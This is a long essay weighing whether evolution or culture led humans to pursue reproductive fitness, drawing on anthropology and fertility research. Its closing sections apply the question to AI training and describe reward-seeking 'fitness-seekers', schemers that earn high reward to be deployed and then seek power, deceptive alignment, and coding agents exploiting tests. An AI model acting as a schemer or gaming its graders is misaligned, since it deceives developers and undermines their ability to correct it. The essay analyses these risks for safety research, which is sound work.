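Women in some Fijian communities avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. Boyd and colleagues report that this reduces fish poisoning, although the women give quite different reasons for it. Boyd and colleagues also give a weaker main example, suggesting that people in the Americas learned to enjoy chilli peppers, which cause pain, because cooking meat with them protected people from infection. Lindell Bromham and colleagues compared cuisines from around the world in 2021 and found little evidence that infection risk explains where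 people eat spicy food. The example does show that people can learn from others to enjoy something they naturally dislike.

Suppose a girl copies ten practices that each raise her fitness by 5 per cent and two that each lower it by 5 per cent. Her fitness is about 47 per cent higher than if she had copied nothing. She would do better without the two harmful practices, but if she were suspicious enough to reject them, she might also reject several useful ones.

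A harmful practice can also spread because children learn from people other than their parents. Boyd and colleagues suggest that copying prestigious people may have led others to risk their lives on icy mountains or live in celibate seclusion. Suppose that men who climb have 25 per cent fewer sons on average because some of them die young, but are twice as likely as other men to become local heroes. Half the boys take after their fathers, and half take after a hero. While climbing is rare, the number of climbers changes in each generation by a factor of about

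½ × 0.75 + ½ × 2 = 1.375.

Climbing spreads even though climbers have fewer sons, because other people's sons copy them. Selection might eventually make boys less impressed by heroes. But if the best hunters are also heroes, those boys would also learn less about hunting.

Evolutionary psychology usually attributes maladaptive behaviour to changes in the environment since the Pleistocene, but Boyd and Richerson think culture would have spread some harmful practices even during the Pleistocene. The two explanations are compatible. Cheap sugar explains tooth decay better than prestige does, but environmental change does not by itself explain why people came to admire mountain climbing, since the ancestral environment also had mountains.

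### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

These models are relevant to why humans have been so successful. Tooby, Cosmides and the psychologist Steven Pinker hold that people occupy a *cognitive niche*, surviving mainly by reasoning about cause and effect to improvise tools, traps and plans. Each person has less to work out because many people can use one person's discovery. Boyd and colleagues reply that people occupy a *cultural niche*, surviving mainly by using knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

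Their best-known example is the British explorer John Franklin's Arctic expedition. In 1846 the ice trapped his two ships near King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. His men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had about two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

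This comparison is not entirely fair to Franklin's men. There were more than a hundred of them, and the Netsilik hunted in much smaller groups, so even expert hunters might have struggled to feed everyone. Some of the men may also have been ill from lead in their tinned food.

A group of Inuit in north-west Greenland provides better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks, fish spears and bows. They remembered the tools and would have found them useful, but could not recreate them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make the tools, which they adopted at once without needing any extra intelligence.

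But neither case shows that understanding is unimportant. Someone had to notice that a submerged plate steadied the kayak. Pinker argues that cultural products owe their ingenuity to their inventors, and that models of cultural transmission explain how ideas become popular rather than where they come from. Boyd and Richerson answer that most inventors contribute only a small step. John Harrison spent 37 years developing a clock accurate enough for navigation at sea, and even he relied on the work of generations of clockmakers. Their answer seems right for kayaks and clocks, but perhaps less so for simple inventions such as a new knot.

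Social learning alone does not explain human success either. Boyd and Richerson (1996) note that rats, pigeons and octopuses learn from one another, but that other species' culture rarely accumulates beyond what an individual could learn alone.

The disagreement affects how useful it would have been for our ancestors to aim at fitness. The less they understood why their practices worked, the riskier that aim would have been. A Fijian woman who wanted descendants but saw no reason to avoid the forbidden fish might have eaten it, so she would have been safer wanting to do what respected women did.

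### Whether any of these pressures favours fitness as a goal

Learning helps when conditions change, whether the learner wants food or descendants. Someone who discovers more quickly which root is safe will usually have more children, so selection favours quicker learning without favouring either goal. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, selection favoured organisms that responded well to plants and carnivores. This made their rewards a better guide to fitness, but the organisms never came to want fitness itself because they could not sense it.

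Selective copying comes closest to pursuing fitness directly. A young woman deciding whom to imitate could choose the best weaver, the richest woman or the woman with the most living grandchildren. The number of living grandchildren is a fairly direct sign of fitness, and her neighbours can count them. Selection could therefore favour a tendency to copy people with large, healthy families, provided that the families differed for reasons that she could copy. But she might copy such women simply because she admires them, and her admiration would then be another proxy goal.

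Culture could also supply the goal itself. Genes could not easily attach a desire to an idea as abstract as fitness, but parents can tell their children that it is important to have many descendants. Suppose a small group of believers have three children each while their neighbours have two, and 80 per cent of the believers' children keep the belief. The believers produce 2.4 new believers each, so the belief becomes more common. If only 60 per cent keep it, they produce 1.8 and it becomes rarer, even though they still have more children than their neighbours.

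Some of these believers might want to have descendants as an end in itself, which would make them very nearly explicit fitness maximisers. Others might only want to obey God or please their parents, and would have small families if God or their parents preferred it. The belief could spread equally well in both cases, because its spread depends only on how many children believers have and how many of those children go on believing.

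## Whether humans use their intelligence to reproduce more

People learn, plan and copy one another more than any other known animal. If intelligence leads agents to pursue fitness, or to behave as if they did, people with more wealth, status or mental ability than their neighbours should usually have more descendants. In many societies without modern contraception, richer men did have more children. In industrial societies this link is weaker and sometimes reversed, and nearly everyone has far fewer children than they could raise.

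### Wealth and children in traditional societies

In the 1970s the anthropologist William Irons studied the Yomut Turkmen, herders and farmers in northern Iran. He predicted that if people strive for whatever their culture counts as success, the most successful would have the most children. The Yomut valued wealth, and richer men had more children than poorer men of the same age. A man's family had to make a large payment to his bride's family, so rich men could marry younger, remarry sooner and sometimes take a second wife.

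Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found a similar pattern in the 1980s among the Kipsigis, who farm and keep cattle in Kenya. Men with more land had more surviving children, mainly because they had more wives.

The link between men's status and their reproductive success is usually modest. In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 results from 33 non-industrial societies and found an average correlation of 0.19. Differences in status therefore accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success.

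Women in such societies sometimes come close to the number of births that maximises their reproductive success. Among the Dogon, who farm in Mali, the number of surviving children peaked at about four, for women who had given birth ten or eleven times. Women who gave birth more often had no more surviving children, because more of their children died. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and also found a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did.

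These people were roughly as-if fitness maximisers, but we can infer little from this about what they wanted. Alexander (1990) suggests that the goals people seek may be several steps away from reproduction. A man may seek a good reputation. Reputation tends to bring power, power tends to bring wealth, and wealth helps him to raise children, yet he may sincerely deny that he cares about reproductive success. Alexander was a leading defender of the view that human behaviour is adaptive, and even his version of it did not require people to be explicit fitness maximisers.

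### Which humans behave adaptively

The anthropologist Paul Turke defended this kind of research in his 1990 paper *Which Humans Behave Adaptively, and Why Does It Matter?* Turke suggested that consciousness evolved to deal with the new social situations that people with culture keep creating. For example, a young man can imagine what would happen if he married his cousin or joined a raid, and choose accordingly. On this view, researchers can learn about consciousness by comparing how many children result from different choices, though behaviour may go "off track" in some new environments.

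Donald Symons, an anthropologist who helped to develop evolutionary psychology, replied in the same year with *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons 1990). He points out that people who step out of the way of lorries probably have more children than people who don't, but that nobody would study how we avoid lorries by counting those children, because experiments on vision and movement would be far more informative. He also denies that behaviour can go off track, since neither people nor natural selection ever had the goal of maximising fitness.

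Counting children can also mislead. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö, who live in the Amazon rainforest, men who had killed someone had more children than other men of the same age. But Symons notes that such correlations leave out men who have died. If violent men often die young, comparing only living men makes violence look better for fitness than it is.

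One of his examples comes from the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a 12-hour supply. Smokers had fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to find wives. Smokers used planning and persistence to get a drug that damaged their health and probably reduced their fitness, so living in a traditional society doesn't guarantee adaptive behaviour.

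Symons is right that counting children cannot identify the mechanism behind a choice. But those counts, like the data from industrial societies, can help test the claim that people behave as if they were maximising fitness.

### When success stopped bringing more children

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining observed that high-status families did not use their greater resources to have more children during or after the shift to small families (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution. The main exception he found was people who had their children between about 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and he noted that sociobiologists often relied on data from those years.

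Later research has broadly confirmed the contrast, with many exceptions. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that wealthier people, especially men, often have more children in small-scale societies, but that many studies find no link or a negative one where people depend more on markets. In Chile, women who had finished having children had 2.7 on average, and *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* finds that better-off women had fewer than poorer women.

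In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) found no correlation between the social status of men in Quebec and how many children they had. He also asked the men how often they had sex, and used their answers to estimate how many children they could have expected without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in this estimate. He concluded that without contraception and monogamy, higher status would still lead men to have substantially more children.

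This comes close to testing the explicit claim, because people who use contraception know that it lets them have sex without having children. High-status men kept using contraception and still used their status to get sex, as evolved motives would lead them to do. Self-reports of sexual behaviour are not very reliable, though, and 62 per cent is surprisingly large, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the number.

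### Trading quantity for quality

A couple with few children might still be maximising their fitness. If they can give each child more food, schooling and money, those children may be more likely to survive, marry and have families of their own. The couple would have fewer children but more descendants in the long run.

Suppose a couple has n children, who go on to have an average of m(n) children each. The couple then has

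n·m(n)

grandchildren. Two children lead to more grandchildren than four only if m(2) is more than twice m(4). If children from families of four have two children each, children from families of two would need to have more than four each.

Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this defence in 1995 with a sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men from larger families had less education and lower incomes, so there was some trade-off, but these men did not have correspondingly fewer children. The men who had the most children also had the most grandchildren.

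Kaplan proposed that people evolved to seek wealth and status, for themselves and their children, because these once led to more surviving descendants. In a modern economy, parents can almost always improve a child's prospects by spending more on education, so they keep spending and have fewer children. But nearly all children now survive, and few grow up too poor to have families, so the extra spending no longer produces extra descendants.

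A defender could answer that the advantages of wealth might take more than two generations to appear. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) followed about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. The data also covered the cohort's parents, who had 3.2 children on average.

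Growing up in a small family was good for someone's social position. Compared with people from families with seven or more children, those from families with one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, and were much more likely to go to university. These advantages were larger in families that were already well off, and most were still detectable, though smaller, among the original parents' great-grandchildren.

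People who grew up in small families did not go on to have more children. People from the largest families had about 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from the smallest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The children and grandchildren of people from the largest families did not have lower survival, fewer marriages or smaller families.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness as

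Σ r·v,

where the sum runs over all the person's living descendants, r is a descendant's relatedness to that person, and v is the number of further children the descendant can expect to have. A granddaughter who can expect one more child adds 0.25, for example, and a son who is too old to have more children adds nothing. If small families were a good long-term strategy, this total would have been highest for people with an intermediate number of children. In fact it rose in nearly a straight line all the way up to the largest families, although people in this generation had only 1.7 children on average.

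In *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, the economist Jason Collins describes these as two separate trade-offs. Having more children may reduce each child's success in society, and it may also reduce how many children each child goes on to have. The Swedish data show clear signs of the first trade-off and none of the second.

For twentieth-century Sweden, this is strong evidence against the defence, but there are two reasons for caution. First, people with large families may differ from people with small ones in ways that help their descendants to reproduce. For example, parents who love children may pass this love on, which could hide a disadvantage of growing up with many siblings. To test for this disadvantage, researchers would have to give some couples extra children at random, as biologists do with birds by moving eggs between nests.

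Twins are the nearest equivalent in people, because they give a couple one more child than they had planned. In 2005, Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes used twins and birth order to study Norwegian families and found that family size itself had hardly any effect on children's education. If that is right, having fewer children may not even improve each child's prospects much.

The other reason for caution is that Sweden had no famine in these years. Suppose a rich family line and a poor one start at the same size, but the rich one has 10 per cent fewer children in every generation. After ten generations it will be 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent as large as the poor one. If a famine then kills 70 per cent of the poor line and 10 per cent of the rich one, members of the rich line will be three times as likely to survive, and their line will end up slightly larger. Small families could therefore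 have been worthwhile for elites in the past, when disasters were common. This would help to explain how a desire for status evolved, but it gives no reason to think that a Swedish couple who stopped at two children in 1950 were maximising their fitness.

### Education, ability and number of children

Wealth and status measure intelligence only indirectly. A more direct test is whether people who reason and plan well have more children, and the answer differs between men and women.

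Educated women have often had fewer children than other women, while educated men have often had more than other men. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) confirms this difference, which had appeared in an earlier sample of 15,253 girls and 11,842 boys from Estonian schools and in data from Norway, Finland, Sweden and the United States. Such selection pushes the same trait in opposite directions in the two sexes.

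Marika Jalovaara and colleagues compared four Nordic countries in 2019 and found that highly educated women no longer had fewer children than other women in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, though they still did in Finland. In the first three countries, the least educated women were now the most likely to be childless.

A low average number of children can reflect either childlessness or small families. Suppose 30 per cent of men with little schooling never become fathers and the rest have 2.4 children on average, while 15 per cent of graduates never become fathers and the rest have 2.1. Graduates then average more children, 1.79 against 1.68, even though graduate fathers have smaller families. Something like this happened in Uppsala, where sons of better-off parents had more children mainly because fewer of them were childless.

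Income and savings can relate differently to how many children people have. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* used an American survey that began in 1979 and found that men with higher incomes or more savings had more children. Women with higher incomes tended to have fewer, but women with more savings often had more. Other researchers have reached different conclusions from the same survey.

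Intelligence test scores are also related to having children differently in men and women. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay studied all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 who took a test for military service, and found in 2019 that men with higher scores had more children. When they compared brothers to remove the effects of family background, men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than brothers with an average score, while men in the highest-scoring group had only 0.09 more. Satoshi Kanazawa found in 2014 that among people born in Britain in one week of 1958, women who had scored higher as children were more likely to remain childless, but men were not.

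These results do not show that cleverer men try harder to have descendants. Very low scores may make it harder to find a job or a partner, and women may prefer men who are doing well. Wealth appears to help men attract partners. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish men who won large lottery prizes were more likely to marry and had more children, while winning had no clear effect on how many children women had. Because the lottery chose winners at random, the money probably caused the difference.

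Education may lower fertility less than the correlations suggest. When Norway made children stay at school for two more years, the women affected had their first child later but did not have fewer children overall.

### Genes associated with education

Genetic data let researchers study ability without relying on how much schooling people received. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) calculated a genetic score for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. The score adds up the small associations between education and hundreds of thousands of places in the genome. It explained 3.74 per cent of the variation in how much education Icelanders had.

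People with higher scores had slightly fewer children:

| For each extra standard deviation in genetic score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Change in number of children | −0.084 | −0.054 |
| Average number of children | 2.84 | 2.73 |
| Delay in having a first child | 0.59 years | 0.44 years |

The difference came from births at young ages. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to women aged 21 or younger and men aged 22 or younger, the score was no longer linked to the number of children. In their twenties, women with high scores had fewer children than other women, but they made up for this in their thirties.

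Education explains only part of this. Even among women who left school after the compulsory ten years, those with higher scores had fewer children. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects long-term planning and the ability to delay gratification. If they are right, this is a problem for the argument from intelligence, which treats foresight and self-control as abilities that let people pursue fitness. Icelanders with somewhat more of these abilities may have used them to avoid having children early.

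Selection against high scores is slow. A mother passes on half her genes, so mothers' contribution to the change in the average score is about

½ × (−0.084) / 2.84 = −0.015

standard deviations per generation. After including fathers and the longer time between generations in people with high scores, Kong and colleagues estimate a fall of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or one standard deviation in a thousand years. This would lower IQ by about 0.04 points per decade. If the score is a fair sample of all the genes that affect education, the true figure could be 0.3 points. But changes in people's surroundings raised average scores by about 3 points per decade during much of the twentieth century, so they have more than hidden any genetic decline.

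The score reflects some of a person's upbringing as well as their ability, because parents with genes associated with education also tend to provide homes that encourage it. Results from other countries are mixed too. According to the Estonian study, a genetic tendency towards education lowered reproductive success only for men in Wisconsin, while British data link it to fewer children in general.

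Another objection is that schools and intelligence tests measure the wrong thing. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) argues that IQ has little to do with intelligence in the biological sense of adapting to one's environment. It describes Yup'ik children in Alaska who could drive a dog sled across many miles of frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, a journey that would have killed most of their teachers. This is a reasonable criticism of the tests. But if "intelligence" means whatever helps people survive and reproduce, then intelligent people have higher fitness by definition, and we learn nothing about whether learning, planning and self-control increase fitness.

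The size of families matters more here than which group has slightly more children. Even the Swedish men with the highest test scores had about two children on average, though most of them could have fed and housed several more. Symons writes that people in modern industrial societies typically reproduce "far below their potential." Most clever people, then, are not using their intelligence to have as many descendants as they can.

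### Whether selection is strengthening the wish for children

If the wish for children is heritable, selection should now be strengthening it, because when people can easily prevent births, those who want large families are more likely to have them than those who don't.

Family size appears to run in families. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a late-nineteenth-century study of the British upper classes. The correlation between a mother's number of children and her daughter's was 0.21 among 1,000 pairs from the families of peers and baronets, but only 0.04 in a larger and more mixed sample. Researchers have since found positive correlations in many countries.

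Even a small correlation can matter, because large families supply more of the next generation. Suppose four women have 0, 2, 2 and 4 children. The average woman has two, but half of the eight children grow up in the family of four, so the average child comes from a family of three. In general, the average child comes from a family of

m + V/m

children, where m is the average number per woman and V is the variance, which is also 2 in this example. If a woman whose mother had one child more than average has b more than average herself, the average in the next generation will be

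m + b·V/m,

provided nothing else changes. With b = 0.1, it rises from 2 to 2.1.

Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled this process in 2014. In their simulations, people acquired lifestyles from their parents or from others, and some lifestyles led to larger families. When children tended to resemble their parents, birth rates eventually rose. But birth rates could stay low if new lifestyles with small families kept appearing quickly enough, because people whose parents had lived differently adopted them.

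In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied a similar idea to forecasts of the world's population. The United Nations had assumed that birth rates in countries with small families would settle near a long-term average. Collins and Page assumed that family size is partly heritable, so people from large families make up a growing share of each generation. In their forecast, birth rates then rise again, and the population grows larger than the United Nations expected.

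In 2022 Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied that transmission from parents to children does not guarantee growth. The group with large families must also more than replace itself after some of its children have left for other ways of life. The believers with three children each would not grow in number if too few of their children kept the belief.

So far, birth rates have not recovered. The American rate fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2023, and South Korea's fell to 0.72. These declines show that people's surroundings can lower birth rates much faster than selection raises them. They do not refute the projections of Collins and Page, because an effect of 0.1 children per generation would be too small to notice beside changes of this size.

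The resemblance in family size between parents and children may also be weakening. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that, after allowing for social background, the link in France was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found the link stable or growing. If the French result is typical, any recovery in birth rates will take longer.

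Parents and children can resemble each other because of genes, upbringing or both. Researchers can separate these causes by studying twins, or by checking whether people who happen to share more genetic variants have more similar numbers of children. Felix Tropf and colleagues used the second method in 2015 and estimated that common variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in how many children women had.

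Selection can act on such differences within a few generations. On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues analysed the island's family trees in 2011 and attributed much of the fall to genetic change.

None of this shows that selection is favouring a wish for children. Suppose one woman wants four children and has them, while another wants none but keeps forgetting to take her contraceptive pill and also has four. Selection favours whatever heritable traits led each woman to have four children. Selection for traits like forgetfulness is a serious possibility, because nearly half of all pregnancies in the world are unintended, and the Icelandic results suggest that some of the genes now spreading are associated with less planning. As contraceptives come to depend less on remembering to use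 them, family size should depend less on forgetfulness and more on the wish for children.

### What a few generations can tell us

Small families are recent. In most European countries, the number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three between the late nineteenth century and about 1970, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. Liu and Lummaa date the start of the decline in Africa to about the 1980s. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, fewer than three generations ago.

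How far selection could have spread a trait in that time depends on how common the trait was at the start. Suppose 30 per cent of people in 1960 had a strong wish for children, their children always inherited it, and people with the wish had 20 per cent more children than others. After three generations, about 43 per cent of people would have it, but a desire for fitness that was rare in 1960 would still be rare. Real inheritance is much less reliable, so the change would be slower.

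Evolutionary psychologists can therefore explain low fertility by the fact that our motives evolved before contraception. This explanation works well for sex, since Pérusse found that the motive still works but no longer leads to children. It only partly explains why people who want children and can afford them stop at one or two, and Kaplan's account of wealth and status helps to explain this. Brown and Richerson (2014) note that human behavioural ecologists start by expecting behaviour to be optimal, while evolutionary psychologists emphasise mismatches with modern life. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that behavioural ecologists may have neglected industrial societies because low birth rates made these societies look like a poor place to find optimal behaviour.

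Defenders of the argument from intelligence cannot easily use the same excuse, because they claim that intelligence frees people from motives that no longer suit their surroundings. If so, it should help most in a new environment. A healthy couple in Stockholm can work out that a third child would probably increase their number of descendants. Most such couples decide not to have one, and so fail to maximise their fitness, because they want other things.

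These defenders can still argue that selection has not had enough time to act. But the wish to bring up children, which is a proxy goal, is the one most likely to spread. Future researchers could distinguish it from a wish for descendants by asking people whether they would rather adopt a child or donate eggs or sperm to a couple they will never meet. People who want to bring up children should prefer to adopt, while those who want descendants should prefer to donate.

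## Whether training selects AI systems that aim at their own selection

Companies train many AI systems in a way that resembles natural selection. In reinforcement learning, a company scores a model's work and adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high score more likely. Habits that lead to high scores survive, as genes that lead to descendants do. If AI systems are like Tooby and Cosmides's organisms, training should produce models that carry out whatever habits scored well. But if the argument from intelligence is right, a capable enough model should come to aim at the score itself, or at whatever else makes training preserve the model.

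### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* in 2025 to predict what motives training will produce. Mallen developed it further in *Fitness-Seekers*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The model treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are processes inside the AI that influence what it does. A pattern can be as narrow as a habit of checking for missing brackets or as broad as a desire to please the user. The grader scores only behaviour, so training strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the behaviour that pattern produces.

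A coding agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs software, illustrates the steps:

1. A user reports a fault in a program. The agent could look for the cause, or it could change just enough for the program to pass the tests.
2. An automatic grader runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely, so the patterns behind those actions gain influence over the agent.
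4. After many such tasks, the company releases the agent, and the patterns with the most influence control how it behaves for its users.

Mallen then asks which patterns would do most, through the actions they produce in training, to increase their own influence after release.

The simple model of natural selection roughly describes how this works if we replace a design's share of the population with a pattern's share of influence, and numbers of offspring with average reward. Suppose that looking for the cause earns a reward 60 per cent of the time, while doing whatever passes the tests earns one 90 per cent of the time. The ratio of test-passing to looking for the cause then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in each round of training, so test-passing goes from 0.1 per cent of the influence to 99.9 per cent in about 34 rounds. Real training is less regular. But if two patterns always earn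 the same reward, their ratio stays the same, so reward gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Mallen identifies three kinds of motive that could earn very high rewards:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants training to select it, or wants something that directly causes this, such as reward.
- A *schemer* wants something that selection would bring. For example, an agent that wants power in the long run might work for high rewards so that the company releases it.
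- A *kludge* is a mixture of other motives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. A coding agent might want to pass tests and please users without caring about reward.

A fitness-seeker resembles a sperm donor who wants descendants, and a kludge resembles most people, who have various appetites and attachments. The closest human equivalent of a schemer is a man who has children only so that they will look after him in old age.

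Fitness-seekers can differ in what they want. One might want a high reward for its present task, while another might want to be the agent that the company releases, even if this means giving up some reward now. Mallen also describes an agent that cares only about its present action. Training often strengthens an action in proportion to its *return*,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward comes at the end of a task and γ is 1, every action in the task has the same return. An agent that wants return then behaves just like one that wants reward for the whole task. If rewards arrive at several points, the two may behave differently.

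### What behaviour in training cannot show

All three kinds of motive can lead to the same behaviour in training. The fitness-seeker fixes the fault to get a reward, the schemer does so to get the company to release it, and the kludge does so because it likes passing tests. If exploiting a weakness in the tests would earn more reward, all three may do that instead. They could still behave very differently after release, when a schemer might have its first chance to gain power.

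Mallen suggests that developers could learn more from an *honest test*, in which they give an agent real control over its own training inside an isolated system and tell it the truth about its situation. The agent could give itself the highest possible reward, but it would probably realise that the developers might then decide not to release it.

| Agent | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|
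| Fitness-seeker that wants reward now | Gives itself the highest reward |
| Fitness-seeker that wants the company to release it | Declines, so that the company will not reject it |
| Schemer | Declines, for the same reason |
| Kludge | Depends on the mixture of motives |

Even an agent that wants reward may decline the developers' offer if it does not believe them. Training agents to decline such offers may only teach them to distrust the offers, or may favour agents that hide their aims.

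Since reward doesn't favour any of the three kinds of motive, Mallen considers what else might. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that works in every task, and training may strengthen a pattern more if it is useful more often. But a schemer has to keep checking whether a high reward still serves its long-term goal. In training it always does, so the checking is useless and might disappear, as the eyes of cave fish did. The schemer would then become a fitness-seeker. The argument is reasonable, but nobody knows how quickly training removes reasoning that an agent doesn't need.

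Mallen thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, partly because developers can make better motives equally successful in training. For example, if developers know that a coding agent can exploit some of its tests, they can tell it during training that it may do so. An agent that simply follows instructions will then get as much reward as one that wants reward, so training is less likely to replace the obedient agent.

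The behavioural selection model also leaves out reflection, which Mallen considers its most important omission and possibly the main influence on what AI systems will eventually want. An agent that thinks about its goals may change them without being rewarded for it, like the woman who decided to stop resenting her sister. Mallen suspects that a desire for reward would be unstable under reflection. An agent that cares only about its present task has little reason to ensure that it will still care about reward tomorrow, whereas an agent with a long-term goal has good reason to protect it. It is also unclear what wanting reward would mean to an agent with complete control over its own rewards. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and Mallen expects culture to shape what AI systems want in a similar way once they can remember more and learn from one another.

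### How training differs from evolution

Several obstacles that made it hard for people to evolve a desire for fitness are smaller for AI systems. For example, feedback is much faster, since a coding agent may receive its score within minutes. Suppose one way of working passes the tests 60 per cent of the time and another 61 per cent. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, detecting the difference reliably would take about 37,000 attempts with each. A company can make that many attempts by running many copies of an agent at once, and can combine what the copies learn.

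Unlike our ancestors, a language model can learn how selection acts on it. Before reinforcement learning begins, it is trained on a lot of text about AI, including descriptions of reinforcement learning, and may learn what a grader is and what graders usually check. In principle, training can also attach a desire to such an idea more easily than genes could, because it adjusts the network after the network has learned the idea.

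The other conditions under which selection favours agents that aim at fitness may also be easier to meet in AI training. Copies of a model inherit its goals exactly, and one company may train the same model on software, mathematics and customer service. A habit that earns rewards on one task may fail on another, while an agent that works out what the grader rewards can adapt to all of them.

But developers choose the reward and can change it, whereas nobody designed the taste for sugar or could correct it when sweets became cheap. If a company finds that its agent has learned to exploit a test, it can repair the test, penalise the exploit or train the agent on something else. This may make the reward a better guide to what the company wants, but it may also teach the agent that the company is watching for exploits.

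None of this makes fitness-seeking inevitable. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, proxy rewards helped learners even though they received constant feedback about fitness. A habit of writing good code can earn as much reward as a desire for reward, and it doesn't require the agent to work out each time what the grader will score highly.

### The dispute over the evolution analogy

People who worry about AI often cite human evolution as evidence that training may not produce the goals developers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) describes how one process that searches for good solutions can produce another with its own goal. Its example is natural selection, which produced people with many goals besides reproduction. Training a network for one objective might similarly produce a network that pursues another.

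Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour a simpler goal. If a baby cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out what a stubbed toe meant for its distant descendants. A real baby feels pain and knows at once that something is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves as its developers want during training so that they won't change its goals. Mallen would call such a system a schemer.

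Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, drew a stronger conclusion in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the aims its developers intended. Something similar happened with humans. When people became able to reason about genetic fitness, they invented contraception rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

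His argument is almost the reverse of the argument from intelligence, because he expects greater intelligence to reveal how little an agent ever cared about what selection rewarded. The fertility data support his description of people, but they don't establish whether AI training works similarly.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that training selects AI systems that aim at their own selection. In his view, reward is mainly something that changes an agent, and the agent need not want it. A toddler who burns her finger on a stove learns to keep away from it, but she isn't trying to raise a number in her nervous system. A coding agent could similarly learn to write good code without any concept of reward. Training strengthens the thoughts that led to successful actions, so the agent would come to want reward only if thoughts about reward were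 among them.

Turner's argument shows that reinforcement learning does not have to produce a reward-seeker. It counts as much against confident predictions of fitness-seekers as against confident predictions from evolution. But the argument is weaker for language models that already have a concept of reward. Early in training, such a model can reason about what the grader will check, and if this helps it succeed, training will strengthen the habit.

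Quintin Pope objected to the analogy itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), whose title uses Soares's term for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. Evolution changes genes, which affect how the next generation's brains learn and what they find rewarding, whereas training acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour. Pope therefore thinks a person's learning within their lifetime is a better comparison for training. A child who loves ice cream has eaten and enjoyed it, so we would expect her to love it given her own rewards, even if it does little for her fitness.

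Pope is right about this difference, and it gives developers more control over what an AI learns than evolution had over our ancestors. But developers still cannot infer from it whether an agent that always earns high rewards wants reward, power or tidy code. Human learning doesn't settle the question either, since some people take drugs for pleasure alone, while most don't organise their lives around pleasure. Human evolution shows that selection can produce capable agents with goals other than their own selection, but not how likely AI training is to do so.

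### Competition between AI systems

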